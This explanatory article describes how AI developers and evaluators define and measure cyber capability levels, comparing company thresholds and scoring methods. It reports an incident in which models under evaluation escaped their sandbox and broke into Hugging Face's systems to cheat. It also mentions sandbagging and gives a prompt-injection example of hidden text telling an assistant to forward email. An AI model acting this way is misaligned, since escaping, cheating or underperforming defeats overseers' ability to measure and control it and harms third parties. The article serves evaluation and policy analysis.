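# Capability levels in AI security evaluation: how they are defined, tested and used in threat assessment

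## What a security evaluation tests and what a capability label is

A security evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do in a cyberattack, or how well it withstands attacks on itself. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, use the results to sort models into capability levels. A capability level is a named category, such as "High" or "Critical", with a threshold, which is the stated condition a model must meet to belong in it. The levels matter mainly because developers require stronger safeguards for models in higher levels. These safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering and monitoring its use, and limiting who has access.

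OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026 is a typical case. The company built the model to find flaws in software and to write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), OpenAI classified it as Critical for cybersecurity. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the model only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier of its access program for security professionals that covers simulated attacks. Customers of the other tier, Daybreak Blue, who review code, analyze malware and investigate incidents, did not get it.

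OpenAI can release a "Critical" model broadly, as it did two months earlier with its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which it released with heavier protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines these levels, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. The level therefore determines how much protection a model needs, but the company chooses the form it takes. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI relied heavily on choosing which customers could use the model.

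### Attacker and target

In a security evaluation, a model can be on the attacking side, usually as a tool that writes an exploit when a person asks for one. It can also be the attacker itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS uses the case to separate dangerous capability from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend. A model that helps a criminal on request is dangerous without being misaligned, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face were both dangerous and misaligned.

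In the other part, the model is the target. The attacker may use a jailbreak, an input meant to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse, or a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as white text on a web page telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email. Developers report on the two parts separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra covers cyber capability, jailbreaks and prompt injections under separate headings. Irregular, a company that tests models for security, leaves jailbreak testing out of its description of method, *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, on the grounds that such testing is a different type of evaluation from measuring how well a model performs concrete tasks.

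Capability labels can describe either the model used in an attack or the model being attacked. A high label on the attacking model is a warning about how much damage someone could do with it. Researchers who attack models also sort their targets into weaker and stronger ones to help interpret attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Suppose a jailbreak hides a harmful request in a cipher. A weak model that cannot decode the cipher will answer with nonsense, and the attack fails. In a table of success rates, that failure looks the same as a refusal by a well-protected model, even though no safeguard stopped the attack. A low capability label on the target is therefore a reason to distrust an apparently good safety result.

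The same words also describe things other than models. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic discusses whether anyone had found a "critical severity" jailbreak. Here "critical" rates an attack on the model and is unrelated to OpenAI's Critical level.

### Capability, performance, willingness and risk

Much confusion about labels comes from running together four things that can vary independently.

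Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy of the skills that attacks require, defines a capability as the ability to apply knowledge and know-how to achieve a goal, as distinct from merely having the knowledge. A model that can explain how a memory protection works but cannot write an exploit that gets past it has the knowledge but not the capability. Irregular also separates a capability from the domain where someone applies it. Reconnaissance from outside a network before an attack differs greatly from reconnaissance by an intruder already inside. A single level for "cybersecurity" therefore covers several skills, and a model may improve at some without improving at others.

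Performance is what a model did on a particular test, with particular instructions, tools and time. It depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, a model without a command line may fail a task that it would have finished with one. Evaluators observe only performance and have to infer capability from it. A clean success is decent evidence that the model has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring the skill out. Bringing it out, called elicitation, is a large part of an evaluator's work.

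Willingness is whether the model will do what someone asks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how far this can come apart from capability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes defenders who were running into high refusal rates across leading models, and a new Daybreak Blue tier that gave them Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Removing those guardrails taught the model nothing. Users simply got answers that a filter would have stopped. (Strictly, a filter is separate from the model's own inclination to refuse, but a user who gets no answer can't easily tell which was responsible.)

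Comparisons between models often mix differences in skill with differences in willingness to comply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on Sol and trained both to perform better on specialized security tasks and to refuse fewer of them. If it completes more requests than Sol, a count of completed requests cannot show how much of the difference comes from skill and how much from willingness. Deciding what a model should refuse is also hard, because attackers and defenders can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from a programmer about to patch it or from someone looking for a way in. An evaluator measuring capability has to eliminate refusals first, or at least count them separately from failures.

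Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, and it depends on much besides the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The capability is the same in both, but a stranger with unrestricted access to Mythos would pose a greater risk than a stranger using Fable. Risk also depends on who the user is. CSIS describes each actor as starting with a partly built ladder, made of money, expertise, equipment and access. The model adds some of the missing rungs. The same added rungs may take an expert team all the way to a harmful outcome and leave a novice well short of it.

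### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are knowledge questions. The evaluator asks what is wrong with a piece of code, or how a protocol works, and marks the answers against a key. These tests are cheap and quick, but they are the least like an attack.

Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions among human security specialists. The organizers prepare a system with a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it. A solver who submits the right string has evidently broken in, so marking requires no judgment. The tasks are artificial in that the solver knows a solution exists, while an attacker facing a real system can't be sure of that.

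In exploit development, the model tries to produce a working attack on a piece of software. Irregular's taxonomy divides the skills involved into three: finding flaws in code, writing working exploits for them, and recognizing that a service on a network is running a version with a known flaw. Writing exploits includes dealing with defenses such as address space layout randomization, which shuffles the positions of things in memory so that an attack can't aim at a fixed spot. Tests differ in how much of this they require. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on writing end-to-end exploits. Tests also differ in how realistic the software is. For GPT-6 Cyber, Shao reports, OpenAI used the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Developers and security researchers have inspected and hardened both for years, and nobody planted flaws there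 for the model to find. The model might instead find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Success is still fairly easy to recognize. On Linux, for instance, an exploit could take someone with an ordinary account on the machine to "root", the highest level of control.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. OpenAI cites a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, and reports how many times out of ten a model completes it. Ranges test planning and persistence. Irregular leaves these out of its taxonomy because they are not specific to cybersecurity, but observes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. A model might manage every step in isolation and still fail partway through the full attack. However, CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises.

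Expert-led trials are less controlled. Specialists either work with the model on an open-ended problem, steering it and following up promising leads, or judge the quality of its work. OpenAI's work on Firefox and Linux was partly a trial of this kind, since its researchers used the model themselves. A specialist can bring out abilities that a fixed set of tasks would miss, but it is then hard to tell how much of the result is due to the specialist, and another team may not be able to repeat it.

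Human uplift trials address that problem directly. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with other available means, so a trial compares how people with and without the model do on the same task. The examples CSIS discusses come from biology. In one, non-experts tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, some with a leading model and others with only the internet. In another, 153 participants attempted the practical work in a laboratory. Uplift on the written task would not establish uplift in the laboratory. If a model can carry out most of a cyberattack alone, a trial of how much it helps a person may miss the larger part of the concern.

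### From score to decision

Irregular describes risk assessment as combining a model's capability level with threat models. Evaluators run tests and derive the capability level from the scores. Analysts build the threat models, which describe who might attack what, by which steps, and what each step requires. A developer or a government then decides on release, access or safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs.

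Errors can arise during testing, before anyone interprets the score. A poor harness, too little time or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) will make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating inflates the score. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for material that would help them on the test. A score earned with stolen answers does not measure what the test's designers intended, although the theft itself was a fairly impressive demonstration of capability. Chance also affects scores, so Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times.

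Turning scores into a level loses information. A model may do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, and someone has to decide where along that decline to set the boundary. Irregular accepts this loss because decision-makers often need a single number. Test scores also don't always determine the level. When OpenAI first announced that Astra might have reached Critical, it cited expert assessments alongside its evaluations and concluded that it could not rule the capability out. That is a weaker claim than saying the model has the capability, and the label "Critical" alone doesn't show which claim is being made.

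Using a capability level to assess a threat requires assumptions about the world outside the test. Analysts may misjudge what attackers already have or which obstacle is stopping them, and can then overestimate or underestimate the danger even if the level is correct. For example, if a group already employs people who write good exploits, a model that does the same changes less for that group than analysts might expect from its label, unless the model also works much faster or at greater scale.

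The decision itself can be too cautious or not cautious enough. CyberScoop reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that harmless requests would sometimes trigger its safeguards. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, and accepted that the filters would still block some benign uses. If a model's level were inflated, defenders would have benign requests blocked for no benefit. Developers may also deliberately act before the evidence shows that a model has reached a level. Before its models had reached High, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new one could.

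Under its framework, OpenAI judges the risk of deploying a model with safeguards in place, and on that basis it considered Astra fit for release despite the model's capability level. The judgment therefore depends on tests of what Astra can do to others and on tests of attacks against Astra itself. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that those attack tests missed, the risk estimate is too low, even if the capability level was right.

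## How developers define capability levels

Developers assign a model to a capability level by checking it against a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds developers use for cyberattack capabilities. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so the comparison partly covers its own members' policies.

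### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum distinguishes thresholds by what the developer measures: compute, risk, capability or outcome.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. Developers can measure training compute more easily than anything else on the list, but a model trained with more compute isn't always more dangerous.

A risk threshold is the likelihood or severity at which a developer considers a harm unacceptable. This is the most direct approach because it is defined in terms of harm, which is what everyone is trying to avoid. But nobody can estimate future risk reliably, which is also a problem for proposals to derive other thresholds from an acceptable amount of expected harm.

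A capability threshold describes something a model can do. Capability tracks risk better than compute does, and evaluators can test for it more easily than they can estimate risk. They still have to work out which capabilities matter most for real attacks, which the Forum considers an unsolved problem.

An outcome threshold describes a harmful scenario, and evaluators assess how much the model would contribute to it. This keeps the threshold close to actual harm. However, scenarios that are realistic and cover the possibilities are hard to write and hard to test a model against.

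The Forum suggests first using compute to pick out the models that need attention, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. Most of the Forum's members use capability thresholds for cyber, but the categories overlap in practice. The Forum classes Google's cyber level as a capability threshold, although the level's wording is mostly about expected harm. It classes Meta's levels as outcome thresholds, although one of them, the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days, describes a capability.

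Most of the cyber thresholds are variations on two capabilities: letting people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without a person.

### The cyber definitions compared

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally ...". A model equipped with tools is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given "only a high level desired goal".

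This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) gives the same Critical conditions. Eleven days later, OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Google entry below comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the table gives the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026.

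The Forum also recorded a cyber threshold for Anthropic in January, but Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. The table includes the January wording for comparison. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber capabilities, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the results in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the scaling policy. To satisfy California law, Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which has capability tiers that cover cyber offense.

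| Company and level | Whose ability the model raises | Task | Target's defenses | Human help allowed | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the finding and exploiting of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations, not stated for flaws | Little or none in the two examples | Not part of the condition |
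| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels, or new strategies carried out end to end | "Hardened", and for exploits also "many" and "critical" | None for exploits, a high-level goal for strategies | Not part of the condition |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | "High impact" cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
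| Amazon | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive operations | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not stated | Some in finding flaws, little in exploiting them | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Compromising a corporate-scale network end to end | Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login | None | The compromise itself |
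| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not stated | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Popular, current software that follows security best practice | None | Not stated beyond "critical" flaws |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | Long-running fraud and scams at scale | Not stated | Not stated | Widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft, Medium | A low-skilled actor | Low-level phishing, spoofing and social engineering | Not stated | A person carries out the attack | Not stated |
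| Microsoft, High | A low-to-medium skilled actor | Creating and conducting attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains or complex malware | Not stated, but targets include critical infrastructure | Allowed | "Highly disruptive or destructive" |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | Finding and exploiting major flaws, or for the expert, new and effective strategies | Not stated for the low-skilled actor, "hardened" for the expert | Allowed | Not stated |
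| Anthropic, January 2026 (since dropped) | Not stated | Enhancing or automating sophisticated attacks, for example with zero-day chains or hidden intrusions | Not stated | Allowed | "Destructive" |

Microsoft also has a Low level, for models that can gather public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack.

Only Amazon and Microsoft say whose ability the model has to raise. OpenAI and Meta reasonably leave this out of the levels where the model must work alone, because the skill of the person who starts it matters much less there. The omission is harder to justify in Google's definition, which is based on uplift, because uplift depends on who is using the model. Developers also tend to focus on beginners. The Forum observes that frameworks generally have no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's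 Critical level is an exception.

Read literally, Microsoft's definitions allow a model to be Critical without being High, though Microsoft presumably didn't intend this. To count as High, a model has to help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. The first way of reaching Critical requires only that the model give a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws.

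Severity does little work in OpenAI's definitions either. The Preparedness Framework is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers much smaller harms, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet its top cyber tier repeats the Critical conditions almost word for word. The harm figures indicate which risks each document is for, but an evaluator deciding whether a model is Critical gets no help from them. (The middle tier repeats the High conditions with one addition, that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".)

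### Google's alert threshold and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. It has set one such level for cyber.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. It doesn't test models continuously, so a model could pass a critical level between full assessments. The alert threshold is meant to give warning of this, and it may be based on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That seems reasonable, since a warning that comes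 too early isn't useful, but it means outsiders can't treat the threshold as fixed.

In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for risks of harm that is "significant" but not severe. Its stated aim was to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner (April 2026 note in Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In the original post, from September 2025, Google had said it was sharpening its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Narrower critical levels exclude more models that are still dangerous, and the tracked tier probably helps to cover them. For a model at a tracked level, Google must apply safeguards in proportion to the risk and judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. At a critical level, it must also produce a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have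 made the severe risks acceptable.

Google has tracked levels in two areas. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is AI research and misalignment, where the level describes a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Cyber has no tracked level, though Google says it may add more levels. For now, a model that enabled significant but not severe cyberattacks would reach no level under the framework. Google might still protect such a model, since Flynn and colleagues write that the company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

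### Naming the attacker: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons specify the attacker's skills and resources. According to the Opus 5 system card, a model is CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches this level if a "well-resourced team" could use it to complete the whole project without recruiting one of "a small number of world-leading specialists", whom the team would otherwise need.

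Anthropic explains several of these terms in footnotes to its scaling policy. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. A small number of specialists might mean hundreds. "Otherwise" might mean a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The harm in question is at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

These details help an evaluator decide whom to recruit for a trial and what resources the comparison group may use. They also show that CB-2 differs from CB-1 in kind as well as difficulty. In principle, a model could supply the rare judgment that an expert team lacks and still fail to get a beginner through basic laboratory work.

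Nobody has written a cyber threshold in quite this way. Such a threshold might describe a criminal group with a million dollars and two experienced hackers. A model would reach the level if it let the group break into a fully patched hospital network without one of the few hundred specialists they would otherwise have needed. People could still disagree about whether a model met that condition, but they would have the same attack in mind.

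Even the definition of CB-1 does not specify what "significantly" means. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as though it had and applied the corresponding safeguards. The company concluded that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, partly because it had evidence that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger in this area.

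### Two borderline models

Most of the cyber definitions combine several conditions, so a model may meet some and miss others. Consider two invented models.

With Tutor's help, a student who has taken one university course in offensive security finds serious, previously unknown flaws in popular software and writes working exploits for them. The student has to choose each step, and Tutor achieves nothing by itself.

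Prowler breaks into an organization's network, moves through it and encrypts the files when given only the organization's name. It relies on known flaws and succeeds only where servers are unpatched and staff reuse passwords, so a competently run network keeps it out.

Microsoft would probably label both models High or above, while Meta and Amazon would probably label neither. OpenAI could call either one High, though the case for Prowler is stronger. Google's definition doesn't determine how to classify either model.

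Tutor qualifies because Microsoft doesn't require autonomy. If the student counts as low-skilled, Tutor meets the first condition for Critical, since it gives meaningful help with both finding and exploiting major flaws. Help with finding them alone would not be enough. Prowler exceeds Medium because it executes attacks, which a Medium model doesn't do. It would be High if its attacks were disruptive enough, as an attack on a badly defended hospital surely would be. It might even be Critical if a well-known but unpatched flaw counts as "major".

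Amazon's definition nearly describes Tutor's student, but it also requires the model to automate the exploitation, which Tutor leaves to the student. Tutor could meet the definition if Amazon counted code written on request as automation. Prowler doesn't meet it because Prowler doesn't find new flaws. At Meta, Tutor doesn't meet Cyber 1 or Cyber 2 because both concern automated attacks, and Prowler doesn't meet them because its targets are too weak. Cyber 3 concerns fraud, so it applies to neither Tutor nor Prowler.

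Under OpenAI's definitions, both models fall well short of Critical. Whether they are High depends largely on how one reads the word "including", which introduces the two examples in the definition. If these are only examples, a shortage of skilled people is arguably a bottleneck too, and Tutor helps to remove it. Prowler doesn't fit the example about whole operations, because its targets aren't reasonably hardened. But the example about flaws doesn't mention the target's defenses, and an old flaw that thousands of organizations have failed to patch could well be "operationally relevant". OpenAI also says the danger at High is a large increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack. Prowler could cause such an increase, so High is probably the better reading.

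Whether a model reaches one of Google's capability levels depends on an estimate of harm. One student with Tutor may do little damage, but a hundred thousand students with it may do a great deal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers haven't settled how to compare uplift spread across many novices with uplift that lets a single attacker carry out a very large attack.

Anthropic's scaling policy no longer has a cyber threshold. Tutor arguably met the threshold as worded in January, because a model only had to "enhance" an attack. Prowler might not have met it, because its attacks might not have counted as "sophisticated".

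### Words without definitions

In many of these cases, the answer depended on a single word. The Forum notes that developers require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer has to decide what its chosen word means. If 5% of novices can complete an attack without a model and 15% can with one, the model has tripled their success rate, but most still fail. Two developers could disagree in good faith about whether that uplift is significant.

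The word "many" in OpenAI's Critical definition could refer to programs or to machines. Exploits for two browsers and an operating system cover only three programs but might work on a billion devices.

"Hardened" usually means that a system has current patches and strong protections switched on, but OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical without defining the difference. Meta is more specific, mentioning full patching and multi-factor login, though a network could have both and still have nobody watching for intruders. The Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. The standard also changes as defenders improve, so an unchanged model may find fewer targets it can break into and drop below a threshold.

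Even a plain phrase like "without human intervention" can be read more or less strictly. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra met the Critical threshold, it paraphrased this condition as working "without a person guiding each step". A person who steps in twice during a week-long attack has intervened but hasn't guided each step, so the paraphrase is easier to satisfy than the framework's wording.

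Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's footnote to CB-2 gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Amazon requires uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises whenever someone releases a better tool. If a competitor published an equally capable model, Amazon's model might no longer provide any uplift under this definition, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. Google considers competitors' models only later, when it decides whether the risk of releasing its own model is acceptable. That seems better, because the level then continues to describe the model itself.

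### Room for judgment

Developers have some good reasons for not specifying everything. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too quickly for it to describe in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it relies on written analysis and argument. The Forum thinks a single evaluation will rarely be conclusive, and recommends considering several kinds of evidence together. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can rule a level out, but that doing well on them doesn't prove a model has reached it.

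Strict rules can also work badly. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and it once finished three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility (Anthropic, 2026).

The main argument for defining "significant" uplift is that developers judge their own models. A developer that puts its model in a higher level has to pay for stronger safeguards and may have to delay a release, so it has an incentive to decide that uplift isn't quite significant. This incentive can sway even a developer acting in good faith, and without a definition, outsiders can't show that its decision was wrong. The Forum acknowledges that such subjectivity makes it harder to compare safety standards across companies. Google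 says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

A developer can reduce the problem of vague thresholds by acting before it is sure that a model has crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it had less need to decide exactly where the threshold lay. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having reached a level when it couldn't rule that out. Such a policy helps only if the developer recognizes borderline cases,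 and a vague threshold makes them harder to recognize too.

Outside reviewers have so far provided only a limited check. METR, the AI evaluation group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced them. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so any outside comparison of exact wording soon goes out of date.

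A more critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers the April 2025 version, which OpenAI still uses. Its author thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and is moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. The author also notes that the framework contains almost nothing about evaluations. The cyber threshold matters partly because cyber is the only category in which reaching a level triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI read "hardened" too strictly, it could delay those safeguards as well as the ones against criminals. The author also points out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to a Critical model. The framework only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

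Developers have good reason to stay flexible about how they weigh evidence, but much less reason to leave words undefined. Anthropic can't know today which test will best detect a dangerous model next year, but it was able to say that "a small number" of specialists might mean hundreds. OpenAI could likewise say how many systems count as "many". Such definitions would need updating, but developers revise these documents often anyway. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic had a threshold for AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, which might produce much less than twice the progress. In the next version, about five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in capabilities.

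## How task scores are turned into a level

Developers' cyber thresholds don't specify a required score on a particular test, so evaluators need a rule for converting scores into a level. Irregular has published a simple one.

### The success curve

Irregular first grades tasks by difficulty. Evaluators then calculate the model's success rate at each difficulty and plot the results as a curve. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. Evaluators choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

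Consider an invented model with these results:

| Tier | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Apprentice | 70% | 99.8% |
| Practitioner | 30% | 83% |
| Expert | 12% | 47% |

With a cut-off of 10%, the model is labelled "expert" because it still scores above 10% on the hardest tasks. With a cut-off of 20% the label is "practitioner", and with 50% it is "apprentice". "Expert" here means expert or better, because the test has no harder tasks that could show where the model's score falls to 10%.

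Irregular gives a 10% success rate as an example cut-off and leaves the choice to the evaluator. A sensible cut-off depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can fail in private as many times as their resources allow, so even a low success rate is worrying. An attacker on a live network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so a cut-off of 50% or more makes better sense there.

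The last column shows how much repetition could help. At 12% per attempt, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 53%, so the chance of succeeding at least once is 47%. An evaluator who counted five attempts as one trial and kept the 50% cut-off would raise the model from apprentice to practitioner, just short of expert.

That calculation assumes the model has the same 12% chance on every expert task. A model that always solved one expert task in eight and never solved the others would also score about 12%, but it would still solve only one in eight after five attempts. Real models fall between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results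 on the rest. Any such variation between tasks brings the average chance of solving a task within five attempts below 47%.

### Tiers based on human experience

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes four tiers. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and the institute puts opportunistic cybercriminals in this tier. A practitioner has three to ten years, or specializes in one area, as ransomware developers do. An expert has at least ten years and deep knowledge of several areas. The boundaries are somewhat inexact, as the report's summary describes apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience.

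In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. By late 2025 the best models succeeded on 50%, and that year the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert task. The institute summarized this as a move from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025, which in effect sets the cut-off at a success rate barely above zero. With a 50% cut-off, the best models of 2025 would only just have reached apprentice level.

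The results for 2026 are much less sensitive to the cut-off. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April. The institute gave the model five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, scoring 71.4% on expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

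Small gaps between these scores don't mean much. Mythos Preview has two scores more than four points apart. All four of the later percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which could be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.4 had four more than Opus 4.7. A 50% cut-off would label GPT-5.4 an expert but not Opus 4.7.

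The problem is worse with fewer tasks. For comparisons with older models, the institute uses a subset of 70 tasks, of which 18 are non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and only 8 expert. With a 10% cut-off, reliably solving one expert task is enough to place a model at expert level.

### A whole attack: The Last Ones

Even an expert task tests a narrow set of skills, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step range that OpenAI cites, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to take over the rest. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although it estimated 14 hours in an earlier paper.

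Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of the model. The July figures come from a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
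|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 in the first account, 3 in a later one | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three takeovers and six could easily be luck. The newer version of Mythos Preview probably was stronger, though, because it also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. It simulates an industrial control system, but the first version had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so that failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

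The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, but the steps aren't equally hard. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or more than two thirds. UK AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32.

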